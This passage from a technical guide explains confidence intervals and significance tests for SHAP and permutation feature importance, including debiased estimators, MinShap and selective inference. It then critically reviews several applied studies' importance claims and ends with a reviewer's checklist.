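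Neither μ₀ nor φ is known, so the analyst has to estimate both. If the analyst simply averages the estimated SHAP values, any error in them passes straight into the score. A valid interval would then require the estimate of φ to converge faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible even when the analyst knows the right form of the model. The solution is to add correction terms that cancel the first-order effect of these errors. For the mean squared SHAP, each pair of rows (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) contributes

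φ(X)² + 2φ(X)·[ψ(X, X′) − φ(X)] + α(X′)·[Y′ − μ(X′)].

Here φ and μ are the estimates, and ψ(X, X′) is the SHAP value of row X when X′ is the only background row. The first term is the plain estimate. The second corrects for the difference between the estimated SHAP values and those that μ implies. The third uses the labels to correct μ, and the weight α measures how strongly an error in μ at X′ would affect the score. The final estimate is the average over all pairs of rows, taken in both orders.

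The running example shows what the correction does. Take a feature with fitted coefficient β and true coefficient b. The first term averages β², the second averages 0, and the third averages 2β(b − β), so the total is

2βb − β² = b² − (b − β)².

The true value is b², and the corrected estimate differs from it by the square of the coefficient's error. If X1's fitted coefficient were 0.9 instead of 1.0, the plain estimate would be 0.81 and the corrected one 0.99, while the true value is 1. For X2, the plain estimate is 0.01, the corrected one 0.03 and the true value 0.04. For X3, whose true value is 0, the two estimates are 0.09 and −0.09. They are equally far from 0 because a useless feature has no first-order error to remove. In this example, the corrected estimate has the same formula as SAGE, the score that divides the model's reduction in loss among the features.

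The correction also gives the right standard error. For this example, the formula of Whitehouse and colleagues gives a variance per row of 4b² + 2b⁴. The 4b² term comes from noise in the labels, which makes the coefficient uncertain. The 2b⁴ term comes from the spread of the feature's values, and an ordinary standard error includes only this term. With 10,000 rows, the 95% interval for X2 is 0.04 ± 0.008. The ordinary standard error would give ± 0.001, about seven times too narrow.

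#### Smoothing the absolute value

Correcting for an error in φ requires the slope of the function being averaged. The absolute value has no slope at 0, and many rows may have SHAP values near 0. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |u| with the smooth function |u|·tanh(k|u|), which is 0 at 0 and almost equal to |u| further away. With k = 10, a SHAP value of 0.3 becomes 0.299, but 0.05 becomes only 0.023.

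A larger k brings the smoothed score closer to the real one but makes the estimate more sensitive to errors, so k must grow with the number of rows, n, but not too fast. If SHAP values are not heavily concentrated near 0, k must grow faster than n^(1/4) and slower than n^(1/2). The estimate of φ must then converge faster than n^(−3/8), whereas n^(−1/4) is enough for mean squared SHAP. Confidence intervals are therefore easier to construct for mean squared SHAP.

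#### Assumptions and simulation results

Apart from these convergence rates, the theory requires bounded labels and estimates of φ, μ and the weights that come from separate data. It also requires that combining feature values from different rows gives rows that could occur. An exact copy of a feature breaks this condition, and strong correlation can too. Whitehouse and colleagues take the ratio of a row's likelihood when its features are drawn separately to its likelihood in the real data, and require this ratio to have a finite moment of order slightly above two. For two normally distributed features, this means a correlation below 0.5 in absolute value. The theory does not cover the version of the running example in which X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9.

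Their simulations used five normally distributed features, a nonlinear label and between 500 and 20,000 rows, with six repetitions. They measured the error in the estimated SHAP values of one feature, but did not check how often the intervals contain the true score. A neural network trained with a corrected loss on all the data had a mean squared error of 0.681 at 500 rows and 0.141 at 20,000. An uncorrected network had errors of 1.745 and 0.288, but part of that gap arises because it was trained on only half the data, while the other half was used to estimate μ.

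#### Irrelevant features and the floor on the variance

When b = 0, the variance 4b² + 2b⁴ is also 0. The same happens for any irrelevant feature, because its true SHAP values are all 0 and both correction terms vanish. The estimate then converges faster than 1/√n, and its error no longer follows the normal distribution that the interval relies on. The estimated variance also shrinks towards 0, so the interval narrows around a slightly wrong estimate and isn't guaranteed to contain the true value, 0.

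Whitehouse and colleagues solve this by replacing the estimated variance with a small constant c, chosen by the analyst, whenever the estimate is lower than c. (The paper's formula has min where a lower bound requires max.) With c = 0.01 and 10,000 rows, an irrelevant feature gets an interval of ± 0.002 around an estimate very close to 0, so the interval almost always contains the true value. Features with very weak real effects, here those with a coefficient below about 0.05, get wider intervals than they need. The paper leaves hypothesis tests for whether a feature matters at all to future work, so testing this still requires refitting the model.

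### Intervals for loss-based scores

For a fixed model, a confidence interval is easier to compute for permutation importance, because each held-out row has its own rise in loss. The analyst averages these rises and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of rows to get the standard error. When each row's rise is averaged over many replacement values, the rises for X2 in the running example have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.21. With 400 held-out rows, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.06.

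That interval applies only to the model with a coefficient of 0.1 for X2. The perfect model has a coefficient of 0.2 and an importance of 0.08, which lies outside the interval. Burk and colleagues also offer a nonparametric version of the row-by-row test. Lei and colleagues proposed it for LOCO, which retrains the model without a feature.

The analyst can support a claim about the learner by refitting the model on many random splits and applying the corrected t-test, which widens the interval to allow for the overlap between training sets. Suppose 25 refits, each on 90% of the rows, give a feature an average importance of 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The ordinary standard error of 0.024 gives an interval of 0.03 to 0.13. The corrected standard error of 0.047 gives an interval of −0.02 to 0.18, which includes zero, so the result is no longer significant.

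Even an unlimited number of refits would narrow the interval by only about 14% compared with 25, the larger of the recommended numbers, because the part of the correction that allows for the overlap doesn't shrink as refits are added. The R package by Burk and colleagues warns users who request fewer than 10 refits. It allows the test for every importance score, but the study that recommended 10 to 15 refits examined permutation importance, and Burk and colleagues note that nobody has specifically investigated the test for LOCO.

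For SAGE, Covert and colleagues built a different kind of interval from the variation between the random feature orderings that their algorithm samples, and used it to decide when to stop sampling. Burk and colleagues leave these intervals out of their package because it is unclear how often they contain the true value (their coverage). Sampling more orderings narrows the intervals even with the same model and no new rows, just as extra shuffles do for permutation importance.

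### MinShap: the minimum instead of the average

Shapley's formula averages what a feature adds to each subset of the others. A feature that adds nothing once all the others are known can therefore still get a positive score. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, replace the average with the minimum. In their example, X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise and Y is X3 plus noise, where X1 and each noise term have variance 1. These are the reductions in squared error from adding each feature:

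| Feature | Added first | Added last | Shapley value | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X2 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X3 | 3 | 1 | 1.83 | 1 |

Only X3 carries information that the other features lack, and only X3 has a minimum above 0.

The minimum identifies redundant features correctly if a feature that adds nothing to one subset still adds nothing when that subset is enlarged. Zheng and Raskutti prove that this holds when the label does not cause any of the features and no effects cancel by coincidence. The second condition fails if, for example, the label records whether exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin adds nothing on its own, so both minimums are 0 and the method misses two features that together determine the label. The first condition fails if, for example, the label is a disease and one feature is a fever that the disease causes. A recent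 vaccination may be unrelated to the disease, but it helps the prediction once the fever is known, because the vaccination could also explain the fever.

The test works as follows:

1. Draw K random orderings of the features.
2. For each ordering, add the features one at a time, refitting the model at each step, and record how much the loss falls.
3. For each feature, take the smallest fall over the K orderings.
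4. Declare the feature significant at the 5% level if that fall is at least 2.45 times its standard error.

A variant called Max-p computes a p-value for each ordering and keeps the largest. Both versions need enough orderings that, in at least one, a redundant feature comes after the features that make it redundant. With eight useful features, the chance of this in a single ordering is at least 1/9. The chance that it happens in none of the orderings is therefore at most 39% with eight orderings and 0.3% with 50. But a useful feature must pass in every ordering, so adding orderings lowers the power when the data are limited.

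Zheng and Raskutti tested the method on four kinds of simulated data with 3,000 rows and 20 features, using boosted trees and 50 orderings, over 100 simulations. MinShap and Max-p controlled false positives and were more accurate than three other methods. LOCO selected too many useless features. The generalized covariance measure, which tests whether the residuals of two regressions are correlated, selected too few useful ones. In a smaller experiment with neural networks, 1,000 rows and 10 features, LOCO's false positive rate was above 50%.

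In the simulations by Chamma and colleagues, by contrast, LOCO kept its false positives near 5% but had little power. Zheng and Raskutti attribute LOCO's problems to correlated features that can replace each other, but this would explain missed features better than false ones. Another possible cause is random variation in training. Two networks can differ in accuracy by chance, and a test that treats both networks as fixed will count that difference as real. Repeating LOCO on random halves of the data and keeping only features selected at least 80% of the time controlled its false positives but took much more computing time.

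MinShap is conservative. With small samples, LOCO and the generalized covariance measure had better overall scores because MinShap missed too many useful features. It also did worse when a large share of the features mattered. On California house-value data, a random forest had a mean squared error of 0.346 with the three features selected by MinShap and 0.320 with the seven selected by LOCO, so MinShap probably left out some useful features.

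### Testing features after selecting them

Analysts often rank features by a Shapley score, keep the top few and test only those on the same data. This biases the test, because useless features can score high by chance and be selected. Selecting features on one part of the data and testing them on the other avoids this bias but leaves fewer rows for each step. Selective inference uses all the rows and measures how unusual the result is among data sets that would have led to the same selection.

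Suppose a useless feature's test statistic is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and its observed value is 2.2. The ordinary p-value is 0.028. If the analyst would have selected the feature only if the statistic was at least 1.5, the p-value that accounts for selection is the probability of exceeding 2.2 given a value of at least 1.5, which is 0.028/0.134 = 0.21.

Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, apply this idea to a score like SAGE. The score is the reduction in a penalised training loss when a feature joins a subset of the others, averaged with Shapley's weights. The method selects the k features with the highest scores and then tests one of them:

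1. Split the list of labels into the part that bears on the feature's effect and the rest.
2. Keep the rest fixed, and vary only the size of the relevant part.
3. Find every size at which cross-validation would choose the same penalty and the ranking would select the same k features. With their regression model, this means solving quadratic inequalities, and the solutions form intervals.
4. Compute the probability of a size at least as large as the observed one, given that the size lies in those intervals.

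In simulations with 10 features, none related to the label, the selective inference method used 20 to 60 rows to select two features, then tested one of them. Over ten settings with 10,000 data sets each, it rejected the null hypothesis in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases at the 5% level. The ordinary test, which ignores the selection, rejected it in 14% to 26%. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,530 possible combinations of selected pair, tested feature and penalty rejected it in at most 0.04%. Selective inference had more power than Bonferroni with 20 and 40 rows, but Bonferroni had slightly more with 60 rows and the strongest effects.

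The exact guarantee requires independent normal noise with a known variance, which is rare. Computing the scores also requires going through every subset of the features, so the method is practical only when there are few features.

The null hypothesis is that, if the labels had no noise, adding the feature to any subset of the selected features, including the empty one, would not reduce the loss. Shida and colleagues show that two correlated features selected together can share the same null hypothesis. In their example with one basis function per feature, this happens whenever the two columns are at all correlated in the sample, as real columns almost always are. A useless feature selected alongside a strong one could then get a small p-value because of the strong one. Simulations in which no feature matters cannot reveal this problem.

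### Shuffling SHAP values within matched blocks

Another approach tests SHAP values for single rows against the labels. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use the fact that each prediction is the sum of the feature's own SHAP value and those of all the other features, plus a constant. Their null hypothesis is that the label is independent of the feature's SHAP value once the sum of the others is known. The test needs held-out rows but no retraining:

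1. Compute the SHAP values of every held-out row.
2. Sort the rows by the sum of the other features' SHAP values, and put neighbouring rows into pairs or small blocks.
3. Shuffle within each block, and measure the association between the feature's SHAP values and the labels each time.
4. Compare the real association with the shuffled ones.

In the running example, the blocks for X3 contain rows with similar values of 1.0·x1 + 0.1·x2. Within a block, the remaining label differences are unrelated to 0.3·x3, so X3 should have a small p-value only by chance. The test works without refitting because its statistic uses the labels, unlike mean absolute SHAP, which doesn't change when the held-out labels are shuffled.

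For small test sets, an alternative is to regress the label on the SHAP values, with and without the feature, and compare the two fits with a likelihood-ratio test. This test has more power if its assumptions hold, including that the SHAP values are on a scale where they add up linearly. Both tests apply to one trained model and don't account for the uncertainty from training. They also summarise the other features in a single number. If the model has learned those features badly, that number misses some of their information about the label, and a useless feature correlated with them can look significant.

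The researchers applied the tests to data from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 676 for training and 169 for testing. The model predicted relapse-free survival from gene activity, disease stage, age, sex and tumour site. Retraining it without the genes lowered the C-index, the probability of ranking two patients' outcomes correctly, only from 0.754 to 0.731. But the likelihood-ratio test gave the genes' SHAP values a p-value of 0.00002, compared with 0.29 for age and 0.76 for tumour site. The matching test's p-values were generally larger but followed a similar pattern. These results show that the genes' SHAP values are associated with the outcome, but a single data set is not enough to estimate how often either test flags a useless feature.

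### Tests of a ranking

Many readers of a SHAP chart look only at the order of the features. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether that order is stable when the scores come from random sampling, as KernelSHAP's do. Their first method takes a set of estimated scores and checks, at a chosen confidence level, whether the top K features are correct, and optionally whether their order is too. They also give two algorithms that sample until they identify the top K with probability above 1 − α.

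Suppose two features have estimated SHAP values of 0.50 and 0.46, each with an independent sampling error of 0.02. The difference is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.028, so the order could easily be due to chance. With four times as many samples, the standard error halves to 0.014. If the difference stays at 0.04, it is nearly three standard errors from 0, and the order is fairly certain.

This certainty applies to the scores of one fixed model on given data. In the running example, the analyst can compute the SHAP values exactly, with no sampling error, so X3 ranks above X2 every time. Training on a fresh set of 25 rows can reverse the order. X2's coefficient would be larger in absolute value than X3's in about 64% of training samples. To see this instability, the analyst has to refit the model on resampled rows and count how often each order occurs.

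## Reporting a result and checking someone else's

Researchers often claim more about a chart of SHAP values or permutation importances than the calculation behind it supports. A reader can check a claim by working out which question it is about and whether the researchers ran a calculation that addresses that question.

### Seven questions and their calculations

The sentences in the last column use the running example. The sixth uses the version in which X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1.

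| Question | Calculation | Data needed | A sentence the result would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this prediction? | SHAP values for one row | The model, the row and background data, but no labels | "X3 added 0.6 to this prediction, compared with the average prediction." |
| What moves the output? | Mean absolute SHAP | The model, many rows and background data, but no labels | "X3 moves this model's predictions by 0.24 on average." |
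| What does accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance | The model and held-out rows with labels | "Shuffling X1 raises this model's squared error from 1.10 to 3.10." |
| Does the model beat chance? | Permutation test that shuffles the labels | Held-out labels for a fixed model, or a refit per shuffle for a learner | "None of 999 shuffles gave a loss as low as the real one (p = 0.001)." |
| Is the feature linked to the label? | Permutation test of a simple statistic, such as a correlation | The feature and the label, but no model | "X1 is associated with the label (correlation 0.70, p = 0.001)." |
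| Does it add anything to the other features? | Conditional randomization test, conditional permutation test or LOCO | All the features, the labels, and an extra model or a refit | "We found no evidence that X3 adds to X1 and X2 (p = 0.51)." |
| Does it cause the outcome? | A randomized experiment, or an analysis that relies on known causes | Values set by an experimenter, or causal knowledge from outside the data | "When we set X1 at random, each extra unit raised the label by 1.0 on average." |

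None of the calculations in the first six rows answers the causal question by itself. "Important" can refer to any of the seven rows, so a sentence like those in the last column is more informative.

### Why the causal question needs more

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated a label and five features. Every causal effect in the simulation had a coefficient of 1, and every noise term had variance 1. The fitted linear model was

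ŷ = 0.329·x1 + 0.323·x2 − 0.327·x3 + 0.342·x4 + 0.334·x5,

with an R² of 0.943. The five features appear to matter about equally, but X3, X4 and X5 do not cause the label.

These coefficients arise, for example, if X1 and X2 cause Y, Y causes X4 and X5, and X3 also causes X4. Then x1 + x2, x4 − x3 and x5 are three separate estimates of Y, each differing from Y by noise of variance 1. The best prediction is their average, so every coefficient is 1/3 or −1/3.

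Intervening on X4 would change the prediction but not Y. The coefficient is misleading even for X1, a real cause, because raising X1 by 1 raises Y by at least 1, while the model's X1 term adds only 0.33. With enough data, all five features would have large SHAP values, clearly positive permutation importances and tiny p-values in a conditional test.

X3 is unrelated to Y on its own and helps only because subtracting it makes X4 a better predictor of Y. *cc-Shapley* (2026) calls such a feature a suppressor and gives the example of carbohydrate intake, which is uninformative by itself but helps in interpreting a glucose reading. The paper proposes a Shapley score based on what happens when the other features are set from outside, by intervention, and this score gives the suppressor no credit. Computing it requires knowing which variables cause which. A score based only on interventions gives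 every feature zero when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, however well the symptoms predict the disease.

Molnar and colleagues describe one case in which an ordinary model supports a causal reading. A partial dependence plot gives a feature's average causal effect if the model performs well and the other features are a valid adjustment set, meaning they account for everything that influences both the feature and the label and include no consequences of the feature. The data alone cannot confirm that the adjustment set is valid.

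### Too few shuffles for the p-value

In *What makes a scent trigger a memory?*, Greco-Vuilloud, Ruby and colleagues (2025) had 106 people explore landscape pictures that each contained several odours. On the fourth day, participants said whether they recognised each odour and, if so, which picture it came from. The researchers trained tree-based models to predict both outcomes from eight features, including the odour's intensity, its pleasantness and the number of words the participant used to describe it.

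They computed SHAP values on the training sets and removed features that ranked low in most models. This left seven features for recognition and two for choosing the picture. To test each final model, they shuffled the training labels 100 times and retrained the model each time. They report p = 0.001 for recognition and p = 0.04 for the picture.

A p-value of 0.001 is impossible with 100 shuffles. The researchers define the p-value as the share of shuffled models that did at least as well as the real one, so it can only be a multiple of 0.01. The corrected formula, which also counts the real data, gives at least 1/101. Under that formula, 0.001 would fit 999 shuffles, so either the p-value or the number of shuffles was probably misreported. The value of 0.04 is possible, but if four shuffled models did at least as well as the real one, the corrected p-value is 5/101, or 0.0495.

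Another problem is that the feature selection used the real labels of the same training rows, and the methods section does not mention repeating it after each shuffle. If the researchers selected features only once, the real model had an advantage over the shuffled ones.

The held-out participants played no part in the selection, so their data give a cleaner test. The paper reports how many of their trials the models classified correctly, which is enough to calculate the rest of this table:

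| | Recognising the odour | Choosing the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out trials | 198 | 148 |
| Correct predictions | 128 | 81 |
| Correct if always predicting success | 155 | 81 |
| Accuracy averaged over successes and failures | 56% | 54% |
| Approximate p-value from shuffling held-out labels | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Comparing the models with a constant prediction of success is harsh, because the researchers balanced the two outcomes in training. The averaged accuracy, which would be 50% by chance, is a fairer measure. The p-values were calculated from yes-or-no predictions as if all trials were independent, so a test of the models' AUC might give somewhat different results. At best, these models predict only slightly better than chance, which limits what we can learn about memory from their SHAP values. The researchers acknowledge the weak performance as a limitation.

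For the second outcome, they interpreted a random forest instead of a slightly more accurate boosted-tree model because the forest's SHAP values were larger and more evenly spread. This choice made the SHAP values look stronger, but larger SHAP values mean that a model's predictions vary more, not that the model is closer to the truth.

Greco-Vuilloud and colleagues write that the number of words and emotional strength contributed most to the model's "predictive performance". They base this claim on SHAP values, which don't measure performance. They also write that recognition was "driven by" emotional strength and rich descriptions, but participants rated and described the odours after the memory test. Someone who remembers a smell may find more to write about it, so the effect could run the other way.

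The best evidence for single features comes from separate regressions that accounted for repeated trials by the same person. Their results mostly agreed with those of the models, and they support a sentence such as "participants were more likely to have recognised odours that they later described in more words".

### Keeping 20 features by SHAP

In *Predicting readmission rates in critically ill heart failure patients*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 7,078 intensive-care patients, of whom 1,396 returned to hospital with heart failure within 90 days. They trained four types of model on 67 features and chose a neural network. They computed both permutation importance and SHAP, then built a compact model from the 20 features with the highest SHAP importance.

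Retraining on the chosen features was the right way to check the selection, because SHAP importance doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose without the others. These are the C-indexes, which show how well each model ranks patients:

| Model | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 67 features | 0.7408 | 0.7724 |
| Neural network, 20 features | 0.7390 | 0.7155 |

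The researchers call the compact model's scores "slightly lower". That is fair for the internal patients, but on the external patients the compact model lost about a fifth of the full model's advantage over random guessing, which has a C-index of 0.5. They give no confidence intervals for the C-indexes, so part of the drop could be due to sampling variation.

The external data are also not fully independent of the internal data. The two databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same Boston hospital and cover overlapping years, so some patients may appear in both unless the researchers removed them. That might explain why the full model, unusually, did better on the external patients than on the internal ones.

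The SHAP chart shows how each feature moved the predicted probability of staying out of hospital. From this, Jiang and colleagues describe painkillers, antibacterials and metabolic disorders as "protective factors", and write that longer use of painkillers made readmission less likely. But in their table of patient characteristics, readmitted patients used painkillers for longer, an average of 8.1 days compared with 7.4 for the others. One reason for the difference may be that the model received days of use divided by length of stay, and another that it used 66 other features. Metabolic disorders were about equally common in both groups (76.6% of readmitted patients and 76.1% of the others), so any protective pattern exists only in combination with other features.

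They also suggest that more frequent use of psychoanaleptics, a group of drugs that includes antidepressants, might raise the risk of readmission. Patients who are prescribed these drugs already differ from others, and depression itself could affect readmission. The study also excluded patients who died without being readmitted. A drug that kept people alive could therefore look harmful, because more of them would remain in the data to be readmitted.

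Even a model that predicts the outcome well doesn't show who would benefit from a treatment. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) distinguishes prognostic variables, which are associated with risk, from predictive ones, which indicate how patients will respond to treatment. Explanations of an outcome model mainly identify prognostic variables. Jiang and colleagues caution that importance does not guarantee biological significance. Their results support saying that the model predicted a higher risk of readmission for patients who took psychoanaleptics for more of their stay.

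### Importance measured on 20 experiments

In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, which is multiplied and divided equally among them. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* examined when groups benefit from letting players pay to fine one another. The researchers varied 14 features of the game and ran each setting with and without punishment. They trained models on 150 of these pairs to predict a group's earnings with punishment, then tested them on 20 new settings. The best model, an elastic net, had an R² of 0.53 on the new settings, so it had predictive ability that feature importance could help explain.

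They shuffled each feature 30 times in those 20 settings. Shuffling whether players could chat raised the root mean squared error by 60%. Whether contributing was the default came second, at 18%. Whether players had to contribute all or nothing came third, and the number of rounds came fourth, at 11.5%. Alongside this chart, they show SHAP values for the training games, and they correctly explain that permutation importance measures how much features matter for accuracy, while SHAP values show how features influence predictions.

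The error bars on the importances cover only the randomness of the shuffles. The researchers resampled the 20 settings to get an interval for the model's overall error, which ran from 3.35 to 5.69, but not for the importances. The order of the second and third features could therefore easily be due to chance. Communication's first place is more secure because communication also came first in the other four types of model, although the order of the remaining features varied. The paper reports no p-values for individual features. Its permutation tests concern whether the effect of punishment differs between settings.

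The claim that communication matters more than any other feature "by a factor of three" also depends on the metric. With mean squared error, the increases of 60% and 18% become 156% and 39%, which differ by a factor of four.

This study has a stronger basis for causal claims than the other three because the experimenters set the features themselves. But the model predicts earnings with punishment, and one of its inputs is earnings in the matching game without punishment. Suppose chat raises earnings by 0.10 in both games, so it doesn't change how well punishment works. Each training setting ran only once, so earnings without punishment are a noisy measure, and the model might give them a weight of 0.5. They would then account for only 0.05 of the increase, and communication would account for the other 0.05, giving it positive SHAP values in games with chat.

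The researchers conclude from the SHAP chart that communication has an "unambiguously positive impact on punishment effectiveness". A more direct check would calculate the difference in earnings with and without punishment, then compare that difference between games with and without chat.

### P-values printed beside importances

*Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (Halabi, Alda and colleagues, 2026) followed 178 patients who wore a ring that recorded sleep and activity. Weekly questionnaires identified periods with symptoms of hypomania, a milder form of mania, in 43 of them. The researchers trained tree-based models on 252 features to tell these periods from stable ones. The best models using only ring data had an AUC of 0.91.

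They kept all of a participant's data in either the training or the test part of each split, and computed both SHAP and permutation importance on held-out rows only. They compared the AUC with results from shuffled labels and report p < 0.01. Their statistics section gives 100 label shuffles, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, just low enough for that result. They warn that SHAP values "do not establish that these features causally influence mood state".

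The p-values printed next to the importances are easier to misread. For daily activity, the paper gives these results:

| Feature | Permutation importance | Difference between states, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy (how irregular the pattern is) | 0.25 | 1.92 | < 0.001 |
| Spectral flux (how much the rhythm changes) | 0.02 | 1.46 | < 0.001 |
| Spectral energy (how strong the rhythm is) | 0.01 | 1.01 | < 0.001 |

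The p-values come from a test of whether each feature's values differ between symptomatic and stable periods. The test doesn't involve a model, so the p-values do not show that an importance of 0.01 is distinguishable from zero. A feature can differ strongly between the two periods and still add little to a model that already has similar features, as Halabi and colleagues explain for one of their features.

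They corrected these p-values for only five features per group, although they had picked those five from a much larger set based on importance in the same patients. A Bonferroni correction for all 252 features would require p-values below 0.0002. Differences this large would probably meet that threshold, but "p < 0.001" is too imprecise to confirm it.

The reported sensitivity of 92% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a positive prediction using the same held-out predictions they used to calculate sensitivity. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so this choice doesn't affect it.

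A reviewer should also ask how long the stable periods were. Symptomatic periods lasted 10.7 days on average, and spectral entropy tends to be lower in short series unless the formula corrects for length. If the stable periods were longer, the models may partly have learned to recognise short recordings. Testing on held-out rows or comparing against shuffled labels would not reveal this, because the link between length and label would be real throughout the dataset.

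### A checklist

1. How accurate is the model on held-out rows, and how accurate would a constant prediction be? If the two are close, as in the odour study, the importance scores describe a model that has learned little.
2. Which rows did the scores come from? Permutation importance needs held-out rows, while SHAP can give credit to noise on any rows.
3. Which background data and which version of SHAP did the researchers use? Sarpong and Commey list an all-zero row, the average row and a sample of the training data among the common reference points, and each can give different values. They argue that a ranking should always come with such assumptions.
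4. What did the researchers shuffle, and did they refit the model? Shuffling a feature, the held-out labels or the training labels tests a different null hypothesis.
5. How many times did they shuffle? The number limits how small the p-value can be, and error bars from repeated shuffles cover only the shuffling.
6. How many features did they test? Molnar and colleagues calculate that 50 independent tests of useless features at the 5% level have a 92% chance of at least one false positive. The count should include every feature the researchers considered, not just those in the final table.
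7. Are the features correlated, or related in some other way? A correlation coefficient can miss this. In the odour study, emotional strength is the absolute value of pleasantness, so the second determines the first completely, yet their correlation would be 0 if pleasant and unpleasant ratings were evenly balanced.
8. Did the researchers select features, settings or cut-offs on the same rows that they used for testing? If so, they need to repeat the selection inside every shuffle or test on new rows.
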